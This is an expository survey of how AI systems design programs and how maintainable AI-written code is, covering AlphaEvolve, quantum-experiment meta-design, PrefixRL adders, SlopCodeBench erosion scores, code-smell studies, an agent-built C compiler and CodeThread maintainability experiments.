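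In 2026 Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available as a commercial product on Google Cloud. The user still has to define what counts as a good result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with the system, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. A reviewer therefore needs to read the scoring code as well as the evolved code.

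### One program for a whole class of quantum experiments

Physicists have used automatic search since the mid-2010s to design experiments that put photons, the particles of light, into unusual joint states. The search normally produces one arrangement of equipment for one target state. The computation required grows extremely fast with the number of photons, and people must then figure out why each arrangement works. The physicist Mario Krenn says in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) that this often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all".

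Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, looked for a program that takes a number N and writes out the experiment for that size. They compare this to drawing polygons. Drawings of a triangle, a square and a pentagon are three separate solutions, while "repeat N times: draw a line, then turn left by 360/N degrees" covers every regular polygon. They call such a general program a meta-solution, and they call the search for it meta-design.

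Working backwards from a state to an experiment is hard, but simulating an experiment to find the state it produces is easy. Arlt and colleagues therefore generated 56 million random programs, ran each one for the three smallest sizes, and trained a language model to recover the program from the three resulting states. They gave the model the first three states, with four, six and eight photons, from each of 20 classes that physicists find interesting. For each class, they sampled 800 to 2,500 programs from the model and tested them on larger sizes too.

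For six of the classes, the best program was correct at every size tested. People already knew construction rules for four of these, and the other two rules were new. In both new cases, the program uses a loop to place a building block, which visibly repeats in the experiments as N grows. For another six classes, the best program matched all three examples but produced the wrong states at larger sizes. For the remaining eight, no program matched all three examples.

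The second group of six shows that readable code can mislead a reviewer. One of these programs, for a class called the Dyck 1 states, also placed extra crystals that contributed nothing to the result. The code is short and looks like a general rule, and a reviewer who tested it only on the sizes in the prompt would have approved it. Three examples never determine how a pattern continues. Arlt and colleagues found that every program that was right one size beyond the examples was also right at the next size. This is encouraging but does not prove that these programs work for all N.

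*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026. Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, noted that the model does not check its own output and that nobody had yet built the experiments in a laboratory. Arlt told her that researchers now ask "what should the space of possible configurations look like", a question about encoding.

### Finding the general rule by hand

People can also find a general rule by studying separate designs. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how Krenn and colleagues noticed a previously unknown connection between quantum optics and graph theory while analysing their program's early results. A more recent example is *From Machine-Discovered Graphs to Analytic NOON State Families* (Mahmoudi, Ahmadi and Nouroozi, 2026). In a NOON state, N photons are either all in one beam or all in another, which makes such states useful for precise measurement. A search program called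 PyTheus had found designs for several values of N, but how they worked was unclear.

The three-photon design turns out to rest on some school algebra. If a and b stand for adding a photon to the first or second beam, the equipment carries out the multiplication

(a² + b² − ab)(a + b) = a³ + b³

The terms a²b and ab², which would put photons in both beams, cancel. The larger designs use the same idea with more factors. In the seven-photon design, two products of the machine's settings are about 0.677 and −0.565. These arbitrary-looking numbers are the two solutions of a quadratic equation that Mahmoudi and colleagues derived. They found formulas for every N, so nobody needs to run a new search for each size. They also proved that any design of this general type needs at least N − 2 extra photons to signal success, which is the number their designs use.

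This result is deeper than a working program because it includes a reason and a limit. But it took physicists time to find, and they could do so because the separate designs shared a pattern. When meta-design succeeds, it produces a candidate rule after a few hours of sampling, but it succeeded for fewer than a third of the classes.

### PrefixRL and circuits that always add correctly

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022), from the chip company Nvidia, used reinforcement learning to design adders, the circuits that add two binary numbers. It restricted the form of the circuit so that every design it could reach was correct.

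The slow part of addition is the carry. At each position, two 1s generate a carry (G), two 0s stop any carry (K, for "kill"), and a 1 and a 0 pass on whatever arrives from the right (P). The circuit works out what a block of positions does by combining neighbouring results with an operation ∘, which gives the left-hand result unless that is P, in which case it gives the right-hand result.

Take 0101 + 0011, which is 5 + 3. Numbering the positions from the right, starting at 0, gives x₀ = G, x₁ = P, x₂ = P and x₃ = K. A simple adder works along the row:

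- y₀ = x₀ = G
- y₁ = x₁ ∘ y₀ = P ∘ G = G
- y₂ = x₂ ∘ y₁ = P ∘ G = G
- y₃ = x₃ ∘ y₂ = K ∘ G = K

Carries therefore leave positions 0, 1 and 2 but not position 3, and the sum is 1000, or 8. This takes three operations, each of which has to wait for the one before. A faster adder combines positions 3 and 2 at the same time as it calculates y₁:

- z = x₃ ∘ x₂ = K ∘ P = K
- y₃ = z ∘ y₁ = K ∘ G = K

The answer is the same. There are now four operations instead of three, so the circuit is larger, but it finishes in two steps.

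The grouping never affects the answer because ∘ is associative, just as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4). A prefix graph is a diagram of one such grouping. It is legal if each node combines exactly two adjacent blocks and the graph produces every yᵢ. Each PrefixRL move adds or deletes a node, and an automatic repair step then adds any missing nodes. For example, if the program changes the simple adder by adding a node for positions 3 to 1, that node needs the combined result for positions 2 and 1, so the repair step also adds a node for those.

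A four-bit adder has three optional nodes, which can be included or omitted in eight ways, seven of them legal. A 32-bit adder has 465 optional nodes, so there are up to 2⁴⁶⁵ combinations. The program can explore these freely because the worst it can find is a slow or large adder. Each node computes what one block of positions does with a carry, and a reviewer can check it without studying the rest of the graph. The graph doesn't show why a node in one place saves more area than a node in another.

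The restricted form guaranteed that every graph would produce correct sums. To score a graph, Roy and colleagues used standard design software to turn it into gates, then measured the area and delay. At the same speed, the best results were up to 16.0% smaller than earlier designs for 32 bits and up to 30.2% smaller for 64 bits. When they replaced the measurements with a simple formula, the program found graphs that scored very well, but after conversion to gates, some older designs could be both smaller and faster than these graphs.

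### Code that people can read but not explain

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. It found this method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The published changes to that program include new kinds of random noise, several penalties, and settings that rise and fall in cycles. According to a comment in the code, one passage "encourages exploration by randomly replacing values". But the program replaces the values after it has computed the reconstruction used to calculate its main error, so the replacements affect only two later penalties. The code is readable enough for a careful reader to notice this, but the reader would need an experiment to find out whether the passage helps. Nobody needs to know that to trust the 48-multiplication method, because anyone can check it directly.

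*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in 121 runs from four systems that resemble AlphaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. In the mathematical runs, the typical best program grew by a third, while the number of numerical constants in it grew by 70%. A reader can see that a constant is 0.2, but often the only reason for that value is that the program scored well with it.

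To see how much the constants mattered, they took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the constants, with just 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best score of the entire run. Much of the apparent invention in the later code may therefore be tuning. *VPR-Evolve* (2026), which evolves software for laying out circuits on FPGAs, attributes 62% of its improvement to changes in the code and 38% to tuning afterwards.

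A program's history might help a reader understand it, and VPR-Evolve keeps an annotated record of its changes for this purpose. But Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. They also reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each. The new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score but almost never matched the original code. An explanation of one program's details may therefore be of little help in understanding the next program that solves the same problem.

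Longer programs give a reviewer more to read, but a bigger problem doesn't always need a bigger change. In VPR-Evolve, the largest circuit had the smallest patch and the best overall score.

### Designs that a restricted form leaves out

A narrow encoding can exclude the best design. When Novikov and colleagues allowed AlphaEvolve to change only one function in its matrix program instead of the whole file, the results were clearly worse. But in FunSearch, the fixed skeleton generally improved results, and requiring symmetry raised the cap set bound, even though both restrictions ruled out possible solutions. Searching a smaller space can give better results if the search would never have found the best designs in the larger one.

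For highly symmetric solutions, Novikov and colleagues suspected it was better to evolve a program that constructs the solution directly, as FunSearch does. For irregular ones, they preferred to evolve a program that searches for the solution. The search program may be readable, but the solution it finds can still be a long list of numbers with no evident pattern.

Prefix graphs leave out adders that work on other principles. One well-known type calculates two sums for a block of digits, one for each possible incoming carry, and selects the right one when the carry arrives. A search over Verilog could include such designs, but it could also include circuits that add incorrectly, so every candidate would need a separate check. The extra freedom also doesn't always lead to a much better circuit. *EvolVE* (2026), which runs an evolutionary search over Verilog, cut the delay of a matrix multiplier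 by 12% with no increase in area, but its image-processing circuit was within 1% of the version that engineers had written by hand.

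## Programs that coding agents extend over and over

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve changed only the parts of a program that a person had selected, so the person had already drawn the most important boundary. A coding agent usually gets a description of what the software should do and decides for itself how to organize the code. When someone later asks for another feature, the agent adds it to the existing code. Even if the first version has good boundaries, a long series of quick additions can wear them away.

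Most benchmarks miss this because they ask an agent for one program or one change and then stop. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, instead made agents build on their own earlier code. ("Slop" is slang for AI output that is plentiful and poor.)

### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 programming problems. Each has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At every checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it left at the previous one. It does not receive the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its own design from the code. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

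1. Find exact text or simple patterns in Python files.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code instead of its text.
4. Select code by more complex rules and fix it automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version has to make large rewrites at checkpoints 2 and 5, while one that keeps everything specific to a language behind an interface can add a module for each new language. This interface follows Parnas's advice to isolate decisions that might change, but here nobody tells the agent which decisions those are.

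The specifications describe only what someone can observe from outside, such as commands and their output, and don't prescribe internal functions or files. Orlanski and colleagues also hid the tests, which might have revealed how to organize a good solution. Some earlier benchmarks with several steps replaced the agent's code with a reference solution between steps, and others started from a project that people had built, so agents never had to build on their own early choices.

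### Complexity mass and structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues wanted to measure what happens when an agent keeps patching new cases into functions that are already complicated. They started from cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function. In simple code, this is one more than the number of decisions, such as "if" and "while". Each function then has a complexity mass:

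mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and three functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120. Each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so the three total 60. Only the large function is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/180 = 0.67.

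If the agent splits the large function into two 50-line functions with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls to 0, although the program still makes the same decisions. The split helps a reader if the two functions have clear, separate jobs, but an arbitrary split just makes the reader look in two places.

Erosion also doesn't measure coupling, which is how much functions depend on each other. A program with forty short functions that all modify the same shared data would score 0, even though a change to that data could affect all of them. The score measures only one common way that code gets harder to review.

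A second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

### Results for 15 agents

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models with a prompt that told them to solve the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The table gives the results for six of the models, with erosion and verbosity averaged over the checkpoints. Core tests cover only behaviour that the specification explicitly mentions or shows.

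| Model | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Checkpoints with core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

GPT 5.5 had the best score in every column except core tests, where Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead. The figures in the first column are low partly because tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. The benchmark's designers also excluded any problem that a leading agent could solve in a single attempt.

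Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The share of checkpoints at which the core tests passed fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Later checkpoints may be harder, so these last two figures don't show how much harm the earlier code did. To measure that harm, someone would have to start some agents from eroded code and others from clean code at the same late checkpoint.

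In Opus 4.7's work on a problem called "forge", the program's main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 at the eighth. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library call with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches, one for options written as "--role admin" and one for "--role=admin". It never wrote a shared helper function, so a change to how the program reads options might have to be made fourteen times.

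Across the benchmark, code grew more verbose mainly because the agents duplicated it. Duplicated structure rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed, so the individual lines were about as good at the end as at the beginning.

### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to well-known frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' programs, and verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44. A project's popularity made little difference. Only 18 of the projects were as verbose as the average agent program.

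They also sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects for which they could calculate a trend, compared with 77% of agent runs. It grew by about 0.026 per checkpoint for agents and 0.005 per sampled commit for people. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while two sampled commits might be a day or several years apart.

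The difference in levels is more convincing, but the people and agents weren't doing the same job. Many of the human projects had maintainers who expected to look after the code for years, while the agents were told only to write a correct program.

It is also unclear how much harm erosion does. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02, or practically zero. Its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the total number of lines. Erosion might still matter to a human reviewer, or over many more than eight changes, but the benchmark doesn't test either possibility.

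### Asking for cleaner code

Agents may write eroded code because nobody asked them for better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, including very large functions, heavy nesting and long chains of "if" and "else". The other told the agent to plan first and to refactor at the end.

The first prompt had the larger effect. It reduced average erosion from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4, and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5. With this prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 fall below the human average, so the finding that agent code is twice as eroded as human code depends heavily on the prompt. The paper's abstract gives the initial improvement as "up to a third", which roughly matches the body's maximum for initial verbosity (34.8%) but understates its maximum for initial erosion (62.3%).

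Even with the prompts, code quality worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average, although GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish with the first prompt. The prompts also raised costs by an average of 12.1%, and GPT 5.5 passed all tests at only 9.2% of checkpoints with the first prompt, down from 14.8%.

Giving agents measurements while they worked had a much stronger effect. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models on 35 of the problems. After each turn in which they changed code, one group of agents received general advice on writing clean code, and another received the same advice plus a list of the functions they had just changed that had a complexity above 6. With the list, average erosion was at most 0.022 at every checkpoint. With the advice alone, final erosion ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6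 Luna.

The agents were responding to nearly the same quantity that the score uses, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the decay is avoidable. To check whether this mattered, Chapados and colleagues merged every eligible function that had only one caller back into that caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained, so most of it had come from splitting functions, as in the example with 12 and 100 lines.

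Some of the splits were probably useful. Total branching on SlopCodeBench also fell by 14% to 21% for those three models, which splitting alone would not achieve. The researchers read 20 of the largest reductions across their experiments and found that 17 divided the code into named concepts that someone could test. The reports had no detectable effect on correctness, though the data do not rule out a small loss on SlopCodeBench when agents also received reports on test coverage.

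### Scores of newer models

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), an October review of techniques for improving AI-written code, includes erosion scores for 13 models, eight of which are in the table. DeepSWE is a benchmark of programming tasks in real projects. The third column counts problems that automatic code checkers found in short programs. FrontierCode scores both correctness and quality, and the last column, calculated from Kadam's figures, shows the share of its correctness score that each model lost to quality penalties.

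| Model | DeepSWE tasks solved | Issues per 1,000 lines | SlopCodeBench erosion | FrontierCode quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 21.4 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76% | 21.1 | 0.35 | 14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 22.6 | 0.36 | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 24.3 | 0.41 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 72% | 24.1 | 0.42 | 13% |
| MiniMax M3 | 58% | 26.1 | 0.45 | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16% | 26.5 | 0.57 | 8% |
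| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 29.2 | 0.57 | 15% |

The best three models score close to the human average of 0.34, while the best model in the original study scored 0.49. Scores from different studies are not comparable enough to show that the problem has nearly gone away. Gemma 4 31B, which solves only 16% of the DeepSWE tasks, has a lower erosion score here than 13 of the 15 models in the original study, including Opus 4.7 at 0.76. This may be because a weak model writes less ambitious programs, but the difference could also come from the way each group ran the agents.

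Two studies tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which allows a more direct check. Kadam reports 0.42, while the results of Chapados and colleagues imply roughly 0.63 with no advice or reports. Chapados and colleagues scored only the final checkpoint, left out test code and used different agent software. By the same rough calculation, GPT-6 Luna scored about 0.83 without advice, which is worse than any average in the original study.

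In Kadam's study, where every model faced the same conditions, more capable models had less erosion. The correlation between erosion and DeepSWE scores was −0.97, although each model ran each task only once. Kadam does not give pass rates for SlopCodeBench. Chapados and colleagues describe pass rates on it as near the maximum for their four models, but they counted the share of tests that passed at the end of each problem, which is far more lenient than requiring every test to pass at every checkpoint.

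### Separate files without separate jobs

Erosion measures only the code inside functions, so a program can score well even if its files depend on each other in messy ways. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, looked for such problems with a tool that detects "code smells", patterns in working code that often indicate poor design.

The researchers used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect, engineer and tester. All the agents ran on Qwen-Coder 480B. The researchers requested five programs: two games, a flashcard app, a personal finance tool and an online bookstore. They requested four versions of each, with a growing list of features, for 20 versions in total. In the published example prompts, they requested the whole program each time, whereas agents in SlopCodeBench change the previous version.

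In early trials, the agents often produced a single large script or a class that did almost everything, so Zhu and colleagues told them in every prompt to write modular code. The agents then divided their programs into files, but often only superficially. Two of the most common code smells were scattered functionality, where related behaviour is spread over several files, and unstable dependencies, where a module relies on others that are likely to change. Zhu and colleagues call this combination a "modular mirage". The agents also tended to put most of the decisions into one "manager" class and to repeat the same library calls instead of writing a helper.

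Code that only looks modular, a "modular mirage", can particularly mislead reviewers, who may trust the tidy files and not check how they interact. The need for careful reading is more obvious when all the code is in one enormous file.

The evidence shows that functionality can become scattered when coding agents repeatedly extend a program, but not how often this happens. It comes from one model, one agent system and 20 programs. Projects written by people also have scattered functionality, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure any human-written programs of the same kind.

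Their "Volume-Quality Inverse Law" is less convincing. They found a correlation of 0.94 between a program's total lines of code and its number of architectural smells, and concluded that design collapses as programs grow. But they counted total smells, when smells per thousand lines would have been a better test. A program twice as long should have about twice as many smells even if its quality is the same.

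They also concluded that more detailed prompts don't help, because the number of smells did not differ significantly between the four versions of a program. But the later prompts mostly added features, such as coins and menus in a game, rather than guidance on design, so the experiment did little to test whether such guidance works. With only five programs at each stage, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

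### Do abler models write more bloated code?

Zhu and colleagues make a broader claim that models write more bloated and tightly coupled code as they become more capable. The claim about bloat rests on a different experiment, in which five models solved 90 programming-contest problems in Python. The tool flagged functions that were too long:

| Source of the solutions | Long functions, simple prompt | Long functions, prompt with coding standards |
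|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Human programmers | 1 | – |

The numbers are small, and the pattern is uneven. With the simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer long functions than the smaller Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues explain that when large models failed at a hard problem, they tended to produce long functions because they tried to handle every special case, while small models often stopped at something short and inadequate. A count of long functions therefore partly measures how much of the problem a model tried to solve.

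The tool classified ordinary uses of Python's range function, which programmers use to write loops, as signs of bad design. The researchers therefore excluded two of the smells from their analysis of the contest problems.

Kadam, by contrast, found that models with more success on recent contest problems tended to have fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines of code, with a correlation of −0.96 across the 13 models. An AI judge also gave more capable models higher marks for maintainability, with a correlation of 0.90. The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in the comparison, though it rated Gemini 4 Argon's code slightly above its own.

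Program length is a more direct measure of bloat. On the short tasks that Kadam used to measure maintainability, Opus 5.5 wrote solutions averaging 31 lines, while three much weaker models averaged 38 to 45. Opus 5.5 also had fewer issues per solution, so its lower issue density did not come from padding.

Kadam's evidence is stronger for current models. It covers more models, accounts for length, and its results are similar across several measures. Zhu and colleagues tested models that were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, and their finding may have been true of those models.

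Two doubts remain about the more optimistic view. First, the share of the FrontierCode score that models lose to quality penalties shows no clear trend. Opus 5.5 loses 10% and the much weaker MiniMax M3 loses 8%. More capable models produce more correct work, but by this measure their correct work isn't noticeably cleaner. Second, neither the automatic checkers nor the erosion score tests whether the files of a large program have separate jobs, so the latest models might write shorter functions and still produce modular mirages.

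### A C compiler written by 16 agents

The largest agent-written program with a published expert review is a compiler for the programming language C. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini (February 2026), describes how 16 agents wrote it from scratch in Rust, working in parallel on the same code without active human intervention. They produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000 in model use.

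The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three families of processor. It also compiles the database programs SQLite, Postgres and Redis, according to a summary by the blogger sahilds1 (2026) in *Link*. The agents ran on Opus 4.6, which had a high average erosion score of 0.75 on SlopCodeBench but could evidently still contribute to a large program that works.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code two weeks later in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). Willison, in a blog post with the same title, describes Lattner as generally impressed and quotes his verdict that the code resembles "a competent textbook implementation" of the sort a strong team of undergraduates might produce.

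Compilers have a standard division into parts. A front end reads the source code and turns it into an intermediate form, an optimizer improves that form, and a separate back end for each type of processor turns it into machine instructions. The intermediate form is the interface between these parts, so the same front end works for every type of processor. Lattner's description of the compiler as "textbook" suggests that the agents followed this plan. Generations of compiler writers had already found good boundaries and described them in books, so the agents did not have to discover them.

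The compiler task was also unusually stable, since C has a published standard and the goal of compiling Linux was known from the beginning. The agents in SlopCodeBench had to choose a design before seeing the next specification. The compiler is good evidence that agents can build a large system when the division into parts is well known, but weaker evidence about software whose requirements keep changing.

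sahilds1 explains that Carlini still had to design the tests, the working environment and the feedback that let the agents continue without him. According to Willison, one of the review's main points is that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code.

The compiler also had limitations that Carlini could not remove. For example, it cannot produce the 16-bit code that a traditional PC needs to start booting, so it cannot build every part of a bootable system for such a machine by itself. Such a gap could mean that the model had reached the limit of its ability or that the existing code had become too hard to extend. Knowing that the compiler works and that its code was reviewed favourably is not enough to tell which.

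## What happens when people and agents inherit AI-written code

Erosion scores and code-smell counts measure only indirectly how well a program is divided. A more direct test is to ask someone who did not write the program to change it. If the parts are well separated, that person should finish sooner and break less. Researchers have run this test on code written by agents, with other agents making the changes. The comparable experiment with people making the changes is older and used code that other people had written with AI assistants.

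### How CodeThread makes two tasks out of one

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, introduced CodeThread, a method for comparing how well an agent can build on code by different authors. It starts from existing benchmarks. Each benchmark task has a bug report or feature request from a real software project, the project's code at that time, and tests that a correct solution must pass. CodeThread turns the task into two steps that depend on each other:

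1. Delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, keeping their names and inputs. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it.
2. Give an agent the original request, once on top of the agent's code and once on top of the code that people had written.

Between the steps, a filter keeps the agent's code only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the requested change. The two versions therefore behave the same on these tests. Patel and colleagues compared agents' success rates when they inherited code from a human and when they inherited it from an agent.

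They drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages, and tested four models. The filter removed different tasks for different models, so the main comparison uses the 406 tasks that remained for all four models. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the inherited code came from an agent instead of a person. The last row combines the four benchmarks.

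| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All 406 tasks | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, rose in three and did not change in one. The largest fall was GLM 4.7's, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer edits across several files. The FeatBench figures cover only the 16 tasks that survived for all four models, so Claude's rise of 6.2 points is a difference of one task and GPT-5's fall of 12.5 points is a difference of two.

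Over all 406 tasks, the four models together solved 51% when they inherited human code and 46% when they inherited agent code. The drop is modest, and it doesn't apply to every model. GPT-5 solved 187 tasks with either kind of code. The abstract of a conference version, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, describes the drops as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's total.

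The average fall was largest, at 8.2 points, for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. It was about 4 points for bug fixes.

### Changes that complexity scores miss

To find out why agent code was harder to build on, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 cases in which a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64% of them, the model succeeded on the human code. They then tested which features of the code predicted which version the model would succeed on.

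Four standard measures of the inherited code failed to predict which version would cause trouble: cyclomatic complexity, a variant that penalizes nesting, a count of operators and operands, and the number of lines. The conference abstract reports that agent code brought larger increases in complexity and verbosity. Both findings can be true, since agents may write more complicated code without that complexity causing the next agent's problems. Structural erosion was a similarly poor predictor in SlopCodeBench.

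A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. When it had, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. Here is an invented example, with two versions of a function that looks up a price:

```python
def price(catalogue, item):      # strict version
    return catalogue[item]

def price(catalogue, item):      # lenient version
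    return catalogue.get(item, 0)
```

For an item that is not in the catalogue, the strict version stops with an error and the lenient one returns 0. Both have one line and no branches, and both pass any test that only asks for items in the catalogue. Now someone asks the shop to refuse orders that contain unknown items, and the next developer writes:

```python
def total(catalogue, order):
    try:
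        return sum(price(catalogue, item) for item in order)
    except KeyError:
        return "unknown item"
```

This works with the strict version. With the lenient one, the error never occurs and the shop gives unknown items away. Neither version of the price function is wrong in itself. But other code could reasonably rely on the error, so it was part of the function's interface, and nobody had written that down.

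The real cases are similar. In a TypeScript project, the agent's code gave a clickable option a "disabled" property that the human code did not have, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The next agent gave a new option the same property, and all nine tests for the requested change failed. In a C program, the human version of a function returned zero to report failure to its caller, but for certain error messages the agent's version printed the message and continued.

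Changed checks and error handling account for only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 failures in which the agent's code differed from the human code in more than style. It traced 54 (20.6%) to that difference. About three quarters failed for reasons nobody has identified. The labels seem fairly reliable, since a human check agreed with 48 of 50 on whether a change concerned input checks or error handling, and a second model gave similar results.

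The study's design may also exaggerate the gap. The tests for the second step came from projects whose code people had written, so they may depend on the original author's conventions, and an agent that chose a different but sensible convention would then fail them. Some of the changed checks may also have come from the instructions. In the published example of a task description, the list of edge cases requires an error when two inputs don't match, but the step-by-step instructions include no such check.

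However, the second agent left the difference unchanged in 86% of the 262 failures, so such differences could build up over more than two steps.

CodeThread did not test how well agents divide a program into parts, because people had already chosen the names and inputs of the functions that the agents filled in. It also did not test human maintainers. An agent made every follow-up change that the researchers compared, because recruiting enough developers was not feasible.

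### Developers who extended AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The software was a Java application for finding recipes, about 2,000 lines long, which the researchers had deliberately written badly. In the first phase, participants added a filter for total cooking time, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving, without AI.

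People who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the rest. The times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). Test coverage was 70% in both groups. The average CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains code smells, was 8.49 for the group that inherited AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the other.

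The experiment found no sign that AI assistance made the code harder to extend, but it could have missed a moderate effect. When the first developer was a habitual AI user, the researchers estimated that the second developer took 12% less time, with a plausible range from 45% less to 32% more.

The two kinds of solution did differ in structure. Developers without AI did more to change the boundaries between parts, though individuals varied a great deal. They moved a function from one class to another 1.9 times on average, compared with 0.2 times for developers with AI, who did more renaming and simplifying of individual lines. In the second phase, 18% of those who inherited AI-assisted code introduced a long compound condition, usually by adding a third check to two that were already there, compared with 3% of those who inherited code written without AI. The latter group more often passed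 loose numbers and strings between functions (26% against 8%).

The lead author works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth, so the measure is not neutral here. CodeHealth also rates files one at a time and takes little account of how much code there is. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to the 2,000-line application and received the second-highest score of the first phase. Borg and colleagues warn that AI could bloat codebases even while individual files stay tidy.

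The experiment took place in late 2024. GitHub Copilot was the most common tool among the participants, and none of them handed the whole task to an agent. A person had read and shaped most of the code before anyone inherited it. That may be why the results look better than CodeThread's, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

A single follow-up change can't show what happens over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It identified them by the settings files that Cursor users add to a project's code, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects without such files.

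In the first month after adoption, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but by the third month the gain had disappeared. The number of warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and the total complexity of the code rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. Duplication did not change significantly.

Like the smell counts of Zhu and colleagues, these totals depend heavily on program size. After the researchers adjusted for the amount of code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. So the lasting change that maintainers have to deal with was mostly extra code and, to a lesser extent, code that was more complicated than usual for a project of that size.

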